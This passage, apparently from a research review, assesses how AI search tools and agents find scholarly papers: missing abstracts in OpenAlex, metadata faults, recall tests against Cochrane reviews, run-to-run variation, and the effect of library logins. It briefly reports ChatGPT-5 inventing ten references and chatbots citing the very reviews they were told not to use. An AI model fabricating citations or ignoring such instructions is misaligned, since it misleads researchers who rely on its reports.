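Two large publishers account for many of the missing abstracts. In November 2022, OpenAlex removed the abstracts of Springer Nature articles that were not open access. Augustyn (2023), in *Springer-Nature journals missing abstracts?*, complained on the OpenAlex forum that papers in major journals such as *Nature* had lost their abstracts. Casey Meyer of OpenAlex replied that OpenAlex had removed the abstracts for copyright and licensing reasons, and that most of them had come from Microsoft Academic Graph without an open license.

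Elsevier's closed-access abstracts were then removed from OpenAlex in November 2024. Kramer (2024), in *More open abstracts?*, found that a month earlier OpenAlex had abstracts for 82 percent of Elsevier's journal articles from 2022 to 2024. She estimated that OpenAlex would lose about 1.1 million abstracts from those years and up to 11.5 million from all years.

Her figures also show that before the Elsevier removal, OpenAlex had abstracts for 83 percent of journal articles from 2022 to 2024, compared with 52 percent in Crossref, which relies on publishers to supply them. Elsevier, the American Chemical Society and some other large publishers deposited no abstracts with Crossref, and OpenAlex had obtained theirs elsewhere, including from the publishers' web pages.

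Semantic Scholar seems to have had similar losses. In the replies to Kramer's forum post *Blogpost comparing abstract coverage in Crossref and OpenAlex* (2024), Tay reported that Elicit and Undermind had begun to replace some abstracts with a notice that the content owner had asked them not to display the text. He had seen this only for Springer and Elsevier. A tool may still be able to search an abstract that it cannot show, but Undermind's developers also said that they were missing the abstracts of some Springer journals.

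Kramer thinks that publishers increasingly treat abstracts as a commodity. She points out that Elsevier had launched an AI tool that relies heavily on abstracts and had sold another developer the right to use its journals' abstracts. Webster adds that publishers worry about AI companies collecting their content with little control. Whatever the motive, the removals affect only subscription articles, so they shift what an agent finds toward open-access work.

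### Whether the abstracts have come back

The missing abstracts had not come back by September 2026, at least in engineering. *What Changed in Engineering Writing After Generative AI Chat Assistants* (Cokyasar, 2026) uses OpenAlex's records of 1,839,962 articles published in 256 engineering journals from 2015 to 2025. It takes abstracts from Semantic Scholar when OpenAlex has none, and counts only those with at least forty words.

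| Publisher | Share with an abstract | Articles without one (rounded) |
|---|---|---|
| Royal Society of Chemistry | 3.2% | 31,000 |
| Springer | 21.6% | 50,000 |
| Elsevier | 35.9% | 480,000 |
| IEEE | 97.6% | 6,000 |
| MDPI, Wiley, American Chemical Society and Taylor & Francis together | 99.3% | 4,000 |
| All others | 85.8% | 16,000 |
| Total | 68.0% | 589,000 |

Elsevier, Springer and the Royal Society of Chemistry published 46 percent of these articles but account for about 95 percent of the missing abstracts. Elsevier alone accounts for about 82 percent. Its 35.9 percent includes open-access articles, so the figure for its subscription articles must be lower.

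Semantic Scholar supplied 14.4 percent of the abstracts that Cokyasar obtained, but even with both databases, almost a third of the articles had no abstract.

In early 2026, OpenAlex recovered about 3 million abstracts by fixing a fault that had kept them out of its search service. The abstracts came from publishers' web pages and were all for works from 2024 to 2026. OpenAlex still planned to work on gaps in abstract coverage in the next quarter.

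### Why estimates range from under 1 percent to 45 percent

Rose and colleagues found that 45.5 percent of all works in OpenAlex had no English abstract in May 2024. In *Invisible to humans, visible to machines*, Czuma (2026) requested the abstracts of 4,000 biomedical papers in June 2026 and got 99.4 percent of them from OpenAlex and 98.3 percent from Semantic Scholar. These results can both be right because the two samples have very little in common.

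Czuma randomly selected 4,000 English-language research articles published in 2024 from the open-access part of PubMed Central, an archive of full-text biomedical articles. The sample therefore excluded the main groups in which abstracts are missing, which are subscription-only papers, papers in other languages, old papers and editorials. Crossref had no abstracts for the 360 Elsevier papers in the sample. OpenAlex lacked abstracts for only 23 of the 4,000 papers, so it must have had nearly all of Elsevier's. That fits Kramer's account, in which only closed-access abstracts disappeared.

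Rose and colleagues counted everything that OpenAlex classifies as a work, including tables of contents, advertisements and other items that never had an abstract, as well as papers whose only abstract is in another language. Their figure of 45.5 percent therefore overstates how many English-language studies lost an abstract. They name Elsevier's missing abstracts as one cause, but the removal that Kramer describes cannot have added much to the figure, because their data come from six months earlier.

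Better estimates for ordinary research come from samples between these two. *Academic journals' AI policies fail to curb the surge* (2025) uses 6,704,911 English-language records from established journals, published between January 2021 and June 2025. In OpenAlex, 41.3 percent of them had no abstract. After adding abstracts from Web of Science, a subscription database, the researchers had 5,235,012 usable records. So at least 1.3 million of the 2.8 million records without an abstract in OpenAlex, nearly half, had one in Web of Science.

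| Sample | Date of data | Share without an abstract | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| All OpenAlex works (English abstracts only) | May 2024 | 45.5% | Rose and colleagues |
| Journal articles from 2022–2024 with a Crossref DOI | October 2024 | 17% | Kramer |
| English-language records from established journals, 2021–2025 | Mid-2025 | 41.3% | *Academic journals' AI policies fail to curb the surge* |
| All OpenAlex works, without the 192 million added in 2025 | November 2025 | 40% | Borrego and Urbano |
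| Open-access biomedical research articles from 2024 | June 2026 | 0.6% | Czuma |
| Engineering articles from 2015–2025, with Semantic Scholar added | September 2026 | 32% | Cokyasar |

The Elsevier removal happened between the two measurements and probably explains much of the rise from 17 to 41.3 percent, though the two samples cover different journals. There is less evidence for Semantic Scholar on its own. Information Today's *AI and the problem of identifying concepts from keywords* reports that 25 to 40 percent of the records in a few test searches had no abstract. That is in the same range, but it comes from a small, informal check.

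A single figure for the whole database therefore doesn't help much when checking an agent's search. An open-access medical trial from 2024 almost certainly has an abstract, while a subscription paper in an Elsevier engineering journal probably has none.

### Faulty abstracts

In some records, the text in the abstract field is not a proper abstract. Kim, Holst and Ginis (2026), in *One in Eight OpenAlex Abstracts Has Integrity Issues*, randomly sampled 10,000 English-language journal articles that OpenAlex listed with an abstract and at least one citation. They judged 1,205 of the abstracts, or 12 percent, to be faulty.

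The most common fault, found in 29 percent of the faulty abstracts, was too little content. One record had only the conclusion of a medical abstract, which gave recurrence rates without naming the disease or the treatment. Others contained a citation, a cookie notice, a passage from the introduction, or text cut off at exactly 200 characters. Thousands of chemistry records shared the same description of an abstracting service.

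Some of these faults harm a search more than others. A passage from the introduction in place of the abstract may well contain the right terms and let a query find the paper. A cookie notice gives the paper an embedding that has little to do with its subject, yet the coverage figures above still count the record as having an abstract.

The 12 percent figure depends on how strict the judge is. Two people and two AI models first rated 1,000 of the abstracts separately and rejected between 6 and 23 percent of them. The two people then discussed every disagreement among the four and settled on rules, which Claude Opus 4.6 applied to all 10,000 abstracts. Its verdicts matched the human ones on 96 percent of the first 1,000. The trend over time is clearer than the exact level. The model rejected 20.5 percent of abstracts from before 2000 and 6.5 percent of those from 2020 onward. The sample left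 out uncited and non-English papers, which may well have more faults. Kim and colleagues cite a hand check of 60 records from African journals that also found incomplete abstracts and text that was not an abstract. OpenAlex's broader coverage of Africa may therefore be less useful for searching than the counts suggest.

Smaller errors in the text seem to matter little. Czuma found that OpenAlex dropped special spaces and many typographic marks but kept Greek letters and mathematical symbols in over 95 percent of the abstracts that had them.

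### Wrong labels and missing references

An agent can also lose papers by filtering on an incorrect label. Borrego and Urbano searched OpenAlex for titles containing "new editor in chief" and got 1,751 results, most of which are presumably editorials. OpenAlex labeled 74 percent of them as articles and 20 percent as editorials. A filter for articles would let the mislabeled editorials through, but it would also drop any study mislabeled as an editorial, and the results would not show the omission.

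Inconsistent journal names can also cause searches to miss papers. *A major cleanup of journal records in OpenAlex*, a 2026 post on the OpenAlex blog, reports that OpenAlex merged 27,728 duplicate journal records, affecting more than 6 million works. Before the cleanup, OpenAlex listed 85,611 papers from *JAMA*, a leading medical journal, under the journal's full name as if it were a separate journal, so a search limited to *JAMA* would have missed them.

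Books are particularly hard to track. Haupka (2026), in *Walden*, compared OpenAlex before and after a major rewrite in November 2025. Among works from 2018 to 2024, records from ebook platforms fell from 6.5 million to 3.9 million (39 percent), while records with no source type rose from 6.9 million to 11.6 million (68 percent). Many of the books may have lost their source type, but Haupka compared totals rather than individual records. An agent that filters by source type could miss those books even if OpenAlex still holds them.

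Following citations does not fully make up for these losses, because citation links are incomplete too. *Widespread reference missingness disparities in open scholarly metadata* finds missing references throughout OpenAlex. In November 2025, 64 percent of OpenAlex works listed no references, although many of these, such as datasets and editorials, may have none to list. Borrego and Urbano cite a fairer comparison, which uses the same 16.8 million recent publications in each database. OpenAlex had 586 million references for them, about 19 percent fewer than Web of Science (725 million) or Scopus (727 million).

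The lost references may often be to books and grey literature. Borrego and Urbano describe an article with nine references, of which OpenAlex listed five. The missing four were to a book and three US Department of Education documents, even though OpenAlex had all four works in its index. The rewrite has since added many references. Haupka counted about 16.5 million more for Elsevier articles alone.

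### What open indexes hold that selective ones omit

Supporters of open indexes reply that selective databases leave out far more. Maastricht University Library's *Investing in open research information* explains why the university gave up its Scopus license and became an OpenAlex partner. The reasons include OpenAlex's wider coverage of subjects, non-English material and grey literature, which commercial databases often lack.

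OpenAlex (2026) reported having 477 million works in January, after adding 192 million from repositories and from DataCite, which registers datasets and similar material. But few of the new records are journal articles. In Haupka's comparison of works from 2018 to 2024, journals contributed about 1 percent of the growth and repositories contributed most of it. Another 6.4 million records came from catalogs of physical samples. The additions may help with finding theses or reports, but they will do little to help with finding trials published in journals.

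The best recent comparison of journal coverage is Lovakov and Sterligov (2026), *Comparison of OpenAlex and Scopus coverage of German institutions' publications*. In October 2026 they counted the publications from 2020 to 2025 that OpenAlex and Scopus each had for 2,032 journals in the top tier of Norway's official register. OpenAlex had more for 81 percent of the journals, and about 9 percent more for the median journal.

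The surplus includes book reviews, obituaries and interviews, which a literature review doesn't need. It also includes conference abstracts and posters, which can report results that appear nowhere else. Some of the difference arises only because OpenAlex uses the year an article first appeared online, while Scopus uses the year of the printed issue.

Lovakov and Sterligov also compared the two databases on 200 German institutions, using 639 journals for which both had nearly equal total counts. OpenAlex had 6.8 percent fewer links between papers and institutions. This doesn't affect a search by topic, but an agent looking for a particular laboratory's work would miss some of it.

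These comparisons use totals. OpenAlex can hold more records from a journal than Scopus does and still lack some that Scopus has. Borrego and Urbano cite a study that checked individual publications from one French engineering school, the École des Ponts. OpenAlex had 93 percent of those listed in Web of Science, Scopus or HAL, the French national archive. Searching OpenAlex alone would have missed about one in fourteen of these publications, before any loss from missing abstracts or low ranking.

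## AI search tools compared with finished systematic reviews

Researchers can test an AI search tool against a finished systematic review. They give the tool the review's question, let it search, and count how many of the review's included studies it finds. This count reflects the whole retrieval process, including the ranking and screening that come after indexing.

Results from such tests vary widely. Slides from a National Academies presentation summarize 18 studies that compared 22 tools with searches designed by people. Median recall was 17 percent, but individual results ranged from 0 to 97 percent. Part of this range is probably due to how researchers set up the tests, including how they word the question, how many results they count, and whether they count everything the tool finds or only what it keeps after screening.

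### Elicit and four published reviews

*Comparison of Elicit AI and Traditional Literature Searching in Evidence Syntheses* (Lau and Golder, 2025) tested Elicit's paid systematic-review mode on four recent reviews in February and March 2025. Lau and Golder turned each review's question into a single query. Elicit ranked papers from Semantic Scholar by their titles and abstracts and took the 500 most relevant. It then drafted screening criteria, Lau and Golder edited them to match the review's, and Elicit scored all 500 papers against the edited criteria. When Elicit kept a paper that the review did not include, Lau and Golder asked the review's authors whether it met their criteria.

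| Review | Papers included in the review | Of these, kept by Elicit | Eligible papers only Elicit found | Recall, Elicit | Recall, original search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harms of vaping in young people | 56 | 14 | 2 | 27.6% | 96.6% |
| Cost-effectiveness of physical activity programs | 50 | 12 | 1 | 25.5% | 98.0% |
| Vasodilators in fertility treatment | 48 | 32 | 4 | 69.2% | 92.3% |
| Breast reconstruction after mastectomy | 41 | 12 | 4 | 35.6% | 91.1% |
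| Total or mean | 195 | 70 | 11 | 39.5% | 94.5% |

Recall is measured against every eligible paper that either search found. For vaping, that is 56 + 2 = 58 papers, of which Elicit found 16. This leaves out papers that both searches missed, so the recall figures of 39.5 and 94.5 percent are upper limits. The counts are of papers rather than studies; the 41 papers on breast reconstruction, for example, describe 35 studies.

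Elicit's mean precision of 41.8 percent and the original searches' 7.55 percent were measured at different steps. Elicit's figure is the share of eligible papers among those it kept after screening, while the reviewers' figure is the share among records they had not yet screened. Before screening, Elicit had 500 papers for each question, of which at least 24 to 40 were eligible, an average of about 6 percent. Its search was therefore no more precise than the reviewers' searches. Its practical advantage is that it also did the screening, while the breast reconstruction team had to screen 6,308 records.

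Elicit did best on the fertility review, which concerns a class of drugs. When Ewald and colleagues re-ran Cochrane searches, they also recovered more of the references for drug treatments than for other treatments. Lau and Golder suggest that drug reviews have clearer criteria. Elicit did worst on the two public health reviews, but Golder had worked on both, so they may differ from the two Cochrane reviews in more than topic.

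### Where Elicit lost the papers

Lau and Golder also checked whether Semantic Scholar had a record of each paper that Elicit did not retrieve. Their counts let readers follow the 195 papers through each step.

| Papers remaining | Vaping | Physical activity | Fertility | Breast reconstruction | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Included in the review | 56 | 50 | 48 | 41 | 195 |
| In Semantic Scholar | 51 | 45 | 43 | 41 | 180 |
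| Among the 500 retrieved | 25 | 23 | 36 | 20 | 104 |
| Kept after screening | 14 | 12 | 32 | 12 | 70 |

Of the 125 papers that Elicit missed, 15 (12 percent) were not in Semantic Scholar, 76 (61 percent) were there but not among the 500 retrieved, and 34 (27 percent) were retrieved but screened out.

A more complete index would have helped little. Elicit retrieved 58 percent of the papers in Semantic Scholar and kept 67 percent of those it retrieved. If the 15 absent papers had been in the index and been retrieved and kept at the same rates, Elicit would have kept about 6 more (15 × 0.58 × 0.67). Retrieving all 76 papers that ranked too low would have added about 51 (76 × 0.67). Ewald and colleagues found the same pattern in searches written by people, where three quarters of the missing references were in a database the search covered.

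Some of the 76 papers may have been harder for Elicit to find than this suggests. Elicit reported searching about 126 million papers, while Giustini (2025), in a review of the search tool Undermind, puts Semantic Scholar at 225 million records, so a paper could be in Semantic Scholar but not among those Elicit searched. Other papers may have had no abstract for Elicit to rank. This is most likely for subscription papers, which made up 25 of the 76.

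The counts also don't show where the 76 papers ranked. If most ranked between 501st and 2,000th, Elicit could have recovered them by taking more results. If they ranked around 50,000th, it needed a different query. Sung and colleagues (2026) found that a limit of 500 loses studies even when the collection is far smaller than Elicit's. They used ASReview, a program that ranks records for reviewers to read, on 80,298 candidate abstracts from Cochrane reviews. Of the 419 included publications, 46 (11 percent) were not among the first 500 abstracts for their review.

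The 34 papers lost in screening often failed because the abstract left something unclear, such as the participants' exact ages or whether the study took place in the UK. A human reviewer would normally keep such a paper and check the full text. Elicit also applied its rules inconsistently. It kept nine papers from before 2015 although the criteria excluded them. It scored two copies of the same article 4.1 and 4.8, and kept only the second. One breast reconstruction paper met all the criteria but scored 4.8 and was excluded, while others with the same score were included.

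Lau and Golder ran only one query per review, so their test provides little evidence about agents that rewrite their queries after seeing the first results. *From Fixed Search Workflows to Agentic Academic Search* (Tay, 2026) describes the first generation of AI literature tools as fixed pipelines that agents are only now beginning to replace. Elicit was one of these pipelines in early 2025.

### Newer versions of Elicit

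Elicit has since changed the steps where most of the loss occurred. In October 2025 it added keyword search, and in December it added agents that run several searches. In May 2026, Elicit announced a systematic-review mode that can gather up to 40,000 papers instead of 500, search PubMed and ClinicalTrials.gov directly, and combine keyword searches with embedding retrieval. Elicit says the mode's recall is 95 percent.

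The evidence for that figure is in Tang, Cappelleri and colleagues (2026), *Evaluating AI-Assisted Systematic Literature Review*, a conference abstract by staff of Elicit and the drug company Pfizer. They used the titles of 888 Cochrane reviews as queries and looked for the 7,532 included studies that had a working DOI. Mean recall was 95.0 percent, and for most reviews the search found all of these studies.

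The 95.0 percent result covers retrieval alone, so it is comparable to the 53 percent (104 of 195) in Lau and Golder's test, not the 39.5 percent. Tang and colleagues tested screening separately and on fewer reviews. Abstract screening kept 96.9 percent of the eligible papers, and full-text screening kept 99.5 percent. If all three rates held for the same papers, the whole process would keep about 92 percent (0.950 × 0.969 × 0.995).

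An improvement from 53 to 95 percent is plausible if many of the papers Elicit used to miss ranked just below the old limit. But the second test was also easier. Requiring a DOI excludes many old trials, reports and registry entries, which are among the hardest to find. The title of a Cochrane review usually names the treatment and the patients precisely, and its authors chose it knowing the evidence. The abstract also omits the number of results the search returned, which makes recall hard to interpret, because a search that returned 40,000 papers would probably include most of those on a narrow topic.

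Elicit has published a second test in which the number of results is known. *Evaluating Elicit's Paper Search* uses BioASQ, a collection of 5,486 biomedical questions for which experts had picked papers sufficient for an answer. The table gives the average share of those papers that appeared among the first results.

| Search system | First 10 | First 50 | First 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elicit | 39.0% | 60.3% | 70.8% |
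| Consensus | 36.9% | – | – |
| OpenAlex, keyword search | 28.6% | 47.4% | 63.0% |
| Google Scholar | 28.7% | 40.6% | 50.2% |
| Semantic Scholar | 25.4% | 39.7% | 53.5% |
| OpenAlex, semantic search | 18.3% | 29.9% | – |

All the papers in BioASQ come from PubMed, which the larger indexes mostly cover, so poor ranking probably accounts for most of the misses. Even with the best of these systems, an agent that reads ten results would see about two fifths of the experts' papers, though it could find more by sending several queries. The experts did not list every suitable paper, so a system would get no credit for returning equally good alternatives. Elicit also ran this comparison on its own product, although it released the code and data needed to reproduce its own results.

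An AI search tool can have high average recall and still find nothing for some reviews. *Chained Prompting for Better Systematic Review Search Strategies* (2026) used a language model to write PubMed queries for 81 published reviews, and mean recall was 62 percent. The queries found every included study for 35 reviews and none for 18. An improved version of the method found every study for 62 reviews but none for 3. Someone with a single question can't tell from the average how well the search will work for it.

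### General chatbots and research agents

Many people ask general chatbots medical questions instead of using a specialized tool. For *Do AI chatbots find what experts would?* (2026), Liu, Jin and colleagues asked three chatbots with web search in July 2026 about the topics of 20 new Cochrane reviews. Each prompt asked for primary studies and told the chatbot not to use existing reviews. The researchers worded each question as a patient, a clinician and a researcher would ask it, and ran each version four times, which gave 12 responses per chatbot for each review.

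| Chatbot | Mean recall per response | Studies cited per response | Found in at least one response |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-5.5) | 63.1% | 15.8 | 68.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 37.0% | 12.3 | 53.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 17.3% | 3.9 | 26.9% |

The reviews included 22 studies on average, so a response that cites four cannot have high recall. Of the studies Gemini cited, 69 percent were included in the reviews, compared with 65 percent for ChatGPT and 52 percent for Claude. Much of the difference in recall therefore comes from how many studies each chatbot listed. The three models had similar scores on a general test of knowledge and reasoning, so such scores are a poor guide to how much of a literature a model will report.

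Recall was 42.8 percent when the prompt came from a researcher and 36.1 percent when it came from a patient, although the requests were almost identical.

The chatbots were more likely to cite large trials. Studies cited in at least one response had a median of 195 participants, compared with 97 for those cited in none. After adjusting for age, citation rate and open access, Liu and colleagues found that doubling a trial's size raised the odds of retrieval by 50 percent. Because the missed trials tend to be small, leaving them out should do less damage to a meta-analysis. Together, the responses missed 114 of the 442 included studies, or 26 percent. If every cited study had 195 participants and every missed one had 97, the missed studies would have only 15 percent of the participants. But small trials may be the only evidence on rare side effects or unusual groups of patients.

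Some of the chatbots may have used the Cochrane reviews against which their answers were judged. Eleven of Claude's 240 responses referred to the relevant review despite the instruction. Liu and colleagues saw only the final answers, so the other chatbots could have read the reviews without mentioning them. The study tested ordinary chat, not the deep research modes, which search for longer.

Recall was also low in tests of those longer searches. In *TaxoBench* (2026), the best of seven deep research agents, OpenAI's o3, found 20.9 percent of the papers that experts had cited on a topic. Three newer agents reached at most 25.1 percent, mainly by listing more papers, which lowered their precision. These figures are not directly comparable with recall measured against Cochrane reviews, because the experts chose papers without the written criteria of a systematic review, and two experts on the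 same topic might well cite different papers.

### Differences between repeated runs

A keyword search on a fixed database returns the same records each time, but AI tools often return different ones. *Auditing GenAI Literature Search Workflows* (Kudelka, 2026) examined this with four widely available tools and compared their results with a baseline from a librarian's searches of Scopus, Web of Science and Google Scholar. In some runs the tools received an ordinary request for literature, and in others they translated the request into a Boolean query, with terms joined by AND and OR, which then ran in Scopus. The study counted at most 20 results from each of the sixteen runs.

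The ordinary requests often returned fewer papers than Kudelka had asked for, and the results overlapped little with the librarian's baseline. Some references also had incorrect details or broken DOIs. Boolean queries produced more complete runs and more references that could be checked, but the set of papers still changed from run to run. Checking the references from one run therefore would not reveal that another run would have produced a different list. The audit had sixteen runs across four tools and two search methods, an average of only two per combination, so it shows that the results vary but is too small to measure by how much.

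Liu and colleagues measured how consistently chatbots found the same included studies when a prompt was repeated. They divided the number of included studies that two runs shared by the number that either run found. The average was 0.80 for ChatGPT, 0.61 for Claude and 0.56 for Gemini. Two runs that each find 10 studies and share 7 would score 7 / 13, or 0.54, which is close to Gemini's average, so roughly three in ten of the studies that Gemini found in one run were missing from another.

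Randomness in the language model causes some of this variation. Tay explains that even the settings meant to make a model consistent leave a little randomness, because of rounding and the way computers split up the work. The search can also vary, and retrieving different papers will nearly always change the answer. Companies also update commercial tools without much notice. Lau and Golder could not see the query that Elicit had sent to Semantic Scholar, so nobody could repeat their search exactly.

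Repeating the same search recovered only some of the missed studies. Each Claude response found 37 percent of the studies, and 12 responses together found 53 percent. If chance alone had decided which studies each response found, the 12 would together have found nearly all of them. Most of the misses are therefore systematic, with many of the same studies missed repeatedly. Systematic misses are more serious than random ones because studies that a tool regularly overlooks are more likely to differ from those it finds.

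Adding other tools also has limits. ChatGPT's responses included 303 of the 442 studies, and all the responses from Claude and Gemini together added only 25. Specialized tools may overlap even more. Elicit, Undermind and Consensus all depend heavily on Semantic Scholar, according to slides from the EPPI Centre, a British group that works on review methods. If all three omit a trial, the reason may be that Semantic Scholar lacks it.

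### Studies that the original reviewers missed

All these tests use the finished review as the correct answer, but reviewers miss studies too. In Lau and Golder's test, Elicit found 11 eligible papers that the reviewers had not. Four were fertility trials that were not in MEDLINE or Embase. Of the two vaping papers, one was a report and the other was not in the databases the reviewers had searched. The physical activity paper was in PsycINFO, which the reviewers had searched, but a filter for economic studies had removed it. Elicit's broader index and looser matching helped in these cases, even though its recall was much lower overall. Lau and Golder could not always match the search dates, so a few of the 11 may have appeared after the original searches.

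Automated screening seems to find more eligible studies than finished systematic reviews do. *Automation of Systematic Reviews with Large Language Models* (2025) introduced otto-SR, a system in which language models screen papers and extract data. The researchers used it to repeat and update all 12 reviews in one issue of the Cochrane Library, which involved screening 146,276 records. In the paper's revised version, otto-SR found 114 eligible studies for the main analyses, compared with 64 in the original reviews. With the new data, the result became statistically significant in two reviews and stopped being significant in one.

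Because otto-SR screened records from searches it did not design, these extra studies are not evidence that AI searches better. The 114 studies also come from an update, so some of the additional 50 may be too recent for the original reviews. Other studies were missed because human screeners had the record and rejected it, and estimates of how often that happens differ widely. In the otto-SR tests, pairs of human screeners caught 81.7 percent of eligible papers and otto-SR caught 96.7 percent. Elicit reported in its announcement that two human reviewers caught 98 percent when screening abstracts. If Elicit's figure is more accurate, an AI screener would have far fewer missed studies to recover.

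A language model can also replace the filters that reviewers use to narrow their search results. In *Using large language models to directly screen electronic databases*, researchers had a GPT model read every title and abstract in a sample and pick out the randomized trials. It found them all, while Cochrane's standard filter for such trials missed one. That is a small difference, but reading every record would avoid the kind of mistake that made the physical activity review miss a paper.

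Tools also return papers that a review had good reasons not to include. *AutoSynthesis* (2026) describes a system that carries out a complete meta-analysis, and compares the result with a human meta-analysis of seven studies on how persuasive AI-written messages are. The system included five of the seven studies and added three others. One of these had appeared after the human search ended, and another was a preprint on ResearchGate, which the reviewers had not searched. The third did not belong because it measured which messages people preferred, not which ones persuaded them. After examining the differences, the researchers put recall at six of seven and precision at seven of eight.

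The fairest way to compare AI search tools with systematic reviews is to have experts judge the papers without knowing which source found them. Di Febo, Jeanneret Medina and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative evaluation of artificial intelligence–assisted literature search tools*, did this for four reviews of a pacemaker treatment for heart failure, which included 59 studies in total. They asked the free version of ChatGPT-5 for as many clinical studies on each topic as the review had included, and it found 25 of the 59. Three heart specialists then rated every paper and chose the key studies for each topic.

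| Found by | Papers | Rated relevant | Key studies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 25 | 24 | 12 |
| The reviews only | 34 | 18 | 7 |
| ChatGPT-5 only | 34 | 12 | 7 |

ChatGPT-5 and the reviews each had seven key studies that the other lacked, so a test that counted only the reviews' studies would have given ChatGPT-5 no credit for its seven. The reviews' list was more reliable overall, with 42 relevant papers to ChatGPT-5's 36. ChatGPT-5 also invented ten references, all on the two newer topics and after the eleventh item in a list. The 16 lower-rated papers that only the reviews found were not necessarily mistakes, because the specialists judged relevance strictly and a review must include every study that meets its criteria, however minor.

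Di Febo and colleagues also ran Elicit, Consensus, Scite and PubMed on the same topics, taking up to ten results per query. These searches and ChatGPT-5's answers to similar short requests together found 33 of the 59 studies in the reviews and missed the other 26.

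## What agents find with and without library access

An agent can find far more papers when it runs through a university's library account. Al Kalbani, Schultz and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?*, measured the difference using a set of articles they already had. Schultz had led a 2025 review of the "Spanish plume," a weather pattern that brings severe thunderstorms to western Europe. His team searched Google Scholar, Web of Science and the journals of two meteorological societies for that exact phrase and found 102 peer-reviewed articles from 1968 to 2023. Eighteen discuss the plume in some depth, and the other 84 only mention it.

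### Five tools and 102 known articles

In the summer of 2026, Al Kalbani and colleagues gave five AI tools the same prompt, in which they named the four sources, asked for as many articles as possible and required evidence that each contained the phrase. Three of the tools were the deep research modes of ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. The other two, Codex and Claude Code, are coding agents that run on the user's computer and can use its browser.

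| Tool | Model | Articles found, of 102 |
|---|---|---|
| Codex | GPT-5.6 Sol | 42 |
| ChatGPT Deep Research | GPT-5.6 Sol | 40 |
| Gemini Deep Research | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 16 |
| Claude Code | Claude Opus 5 | 15 |
| Claude, web interface | Claude Opus 5 | 7 |
| All five together | | 57 |

Gemini reported 35 articles but named only 16, so it may have found more than 16. Individual tools found between 4 and 12 of the 18 articles that discuss the plume in depth. Browser and login settings differed between these runs, so the table is not a fair ranking of the models.

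In a controlled comparison, the researchers ran Codex and Claude Code twice with the same prompt. The first run had no library login and no stored cookies. Before the second run, Al Kalbani signed in to the University of Manchester's subscriptions. The counts by period below are calculated from the published percentages.

| Articles | Codex, no login | Codex, login | Claude Code, no login | Claude Code, login |
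|---|---|---|---|---|
| All (102) | 42 | 82 | 15 | 79 |
| Published by Wiley (62) | 21 | 53 | 12 | 53 |
| Other publishers (40) | 21 | 29 | 3 | 26 |
| Before 2000 (18) | 5 | 13 | 1 | 7 |
| 2000–2019 (57) | 21 | 49 | 5 | 47 |
| 2020 onward (27) | 16 | 20 | 9 | 25 |

Without the library login, Codex found nearly three times as many articles as Claude Code. The two found almost the same number when they had the login, so most of the difference came from which articles each could access. Wiley's journals account for 32 of the 40 articles that Codex gained with the login and 41 of the 64 that Claude Code gained.

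Each agent ran only once in each condition. AI searches vary between runs, but probably not by enough to explain the difference between 15 articles and 79. The models may also have seen the 2025 review in training, though that would have helped them in both runs.

### What stopped the agents

Logging in gave the agents access to subscription articles and to some websites that had blocked them as bots. The test can't separate these two effects, but the researchers did identify several barriers.

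Neither agent could use Web of Science without the subscription. Even a subscriber can search only titles, abstracts and keywords there. The phrase "Spanish plume" returned 11 results, compared with 183 in Google Scholar, which searches full text. A flawless search of Web of Science would therefore have found at most 11 of the 102 articles.

Google Scholar was a much better source for this question, but it limits automated use. It interrupted Codex with a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep out bots, and interrupted Claude Code after 15 results.

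Some older articles are online only as scanned images, so a search for the phrase cannot match their text. Wiley's site shows articles from before about 2005 this way in *Weather*, the journal with the most articles in the set. The five tools found 2 of the 11 *Weather* articles from those years, compared with 7 of the 11 from the same years in other journals. Scans cannot fully explain the difference, because the tools also missed 13 of the 24 later articles in *Weather*. The PDFs the researchers had collected all contained machine-readable text, including those of the old articles, so an agent that downloads one should be able to read it. But the agent first needs some other reason to pick that article.

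An agent may be unable to reach an open-access article if the publisher's website blocks the agent. The American Meteorological Society makes its articles free to read after a year, so all 11 of its articles in the set were free. Its website allowed Codex, which found 8 of them without a login, but blocked Claude Code, which found none. If Claude Code had also found 8, its total would have been 23 instead of 15.

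### The "missing middle"

In *AI Is Ruining Scholarship* (The Chronicle of Higher Education, 2026), Mya Poe of Northeastern University and Dylan Dryer of the University of Maine argue that AI-written reviews cite a few foundational works from the 1980s and early 1990s and a cluster of work from 2023 onward, with little in between. They call this gap the "missing middle" and propose that paywalls cause it.

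The Spanish plume data partly support the pattern Poe and Dryer describe. The five tools together found 78 percent of the articles from 2020 onward but 48 percent of those from 1995 to 2019. They also found two of the four articles from before 1995, the two that first described the plume and made its name popular. However, four articles are very few, and the middle period was thinly covered rather than missing.

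The results of the login test fit less well. Without the login, Codex found 28 percent of the articles from before 2000, 37 percent of those from 2000 to 2019 and 59 percent of those from 2020 onward. Claude Code found 6, 9 and 33 percent. Both agents did worst on the oldest articles, so lack of access alone seems to produce a steady decline with age.

Figures for the whole literature also point to a decline. In *The machine use of human beings*, Hook (2026) measured the share of journal articles that are open access, excluding those that are free to read but carry no license. The share was 11 percent for articles from 2000, 52 percent for 2020 and 61 percent for 2025. Paywalls should therefore hide at least as large a share of articles from the 1980s as from the 2000s. Agents without library access probably still find the famous old papers because so many later open-access papers describe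 them.

Tools can cite articles from the middle of the date range less often even when no paywall blocks them. In another part of the test, Al Kalbani and colleagues gave three tools the PDFs of all 102 articles and asked each for a synthesis. NotebookLM, a Google tool that answers from uploaded documents, cited the oldest and newest articles more often than those in between. Codex leaned toward older articles and Claude Code toward newer ones.

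### How far the result carries

Searching for an exact phrase depends on full text more than most review questions do. In 84 of the 102 articles, the phrase was incidental to the subject, so it would seldom appear in the title or abstract. By contrast, the abstract of a trial of telephone therapy for insomnia normally mentions both the treatment and the condition, and an agent can often read it without a subscription. Library access should therefore usually help less with a review of such trials.

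The test of Elicit against four published reviews suggests the same, since only about a third of the papers that ranked too low were subscription papers. *Rethinking the AI Scientist* (2026) describes a research system limited to open-access sources and attributes Elicit's low recall in that test to a similar limit, but most of the missed papers were missed because Elicit ranked them too low.

When the evidence is in the body of a paper, library access matters as much as it did in the Spanish plume test. Such evidence could be a rare side effect, a result for one subgroup, or a method that the abstract does not mention. Screening can also require the full text, as it did for some of the eligible papers that Elicit rejected.

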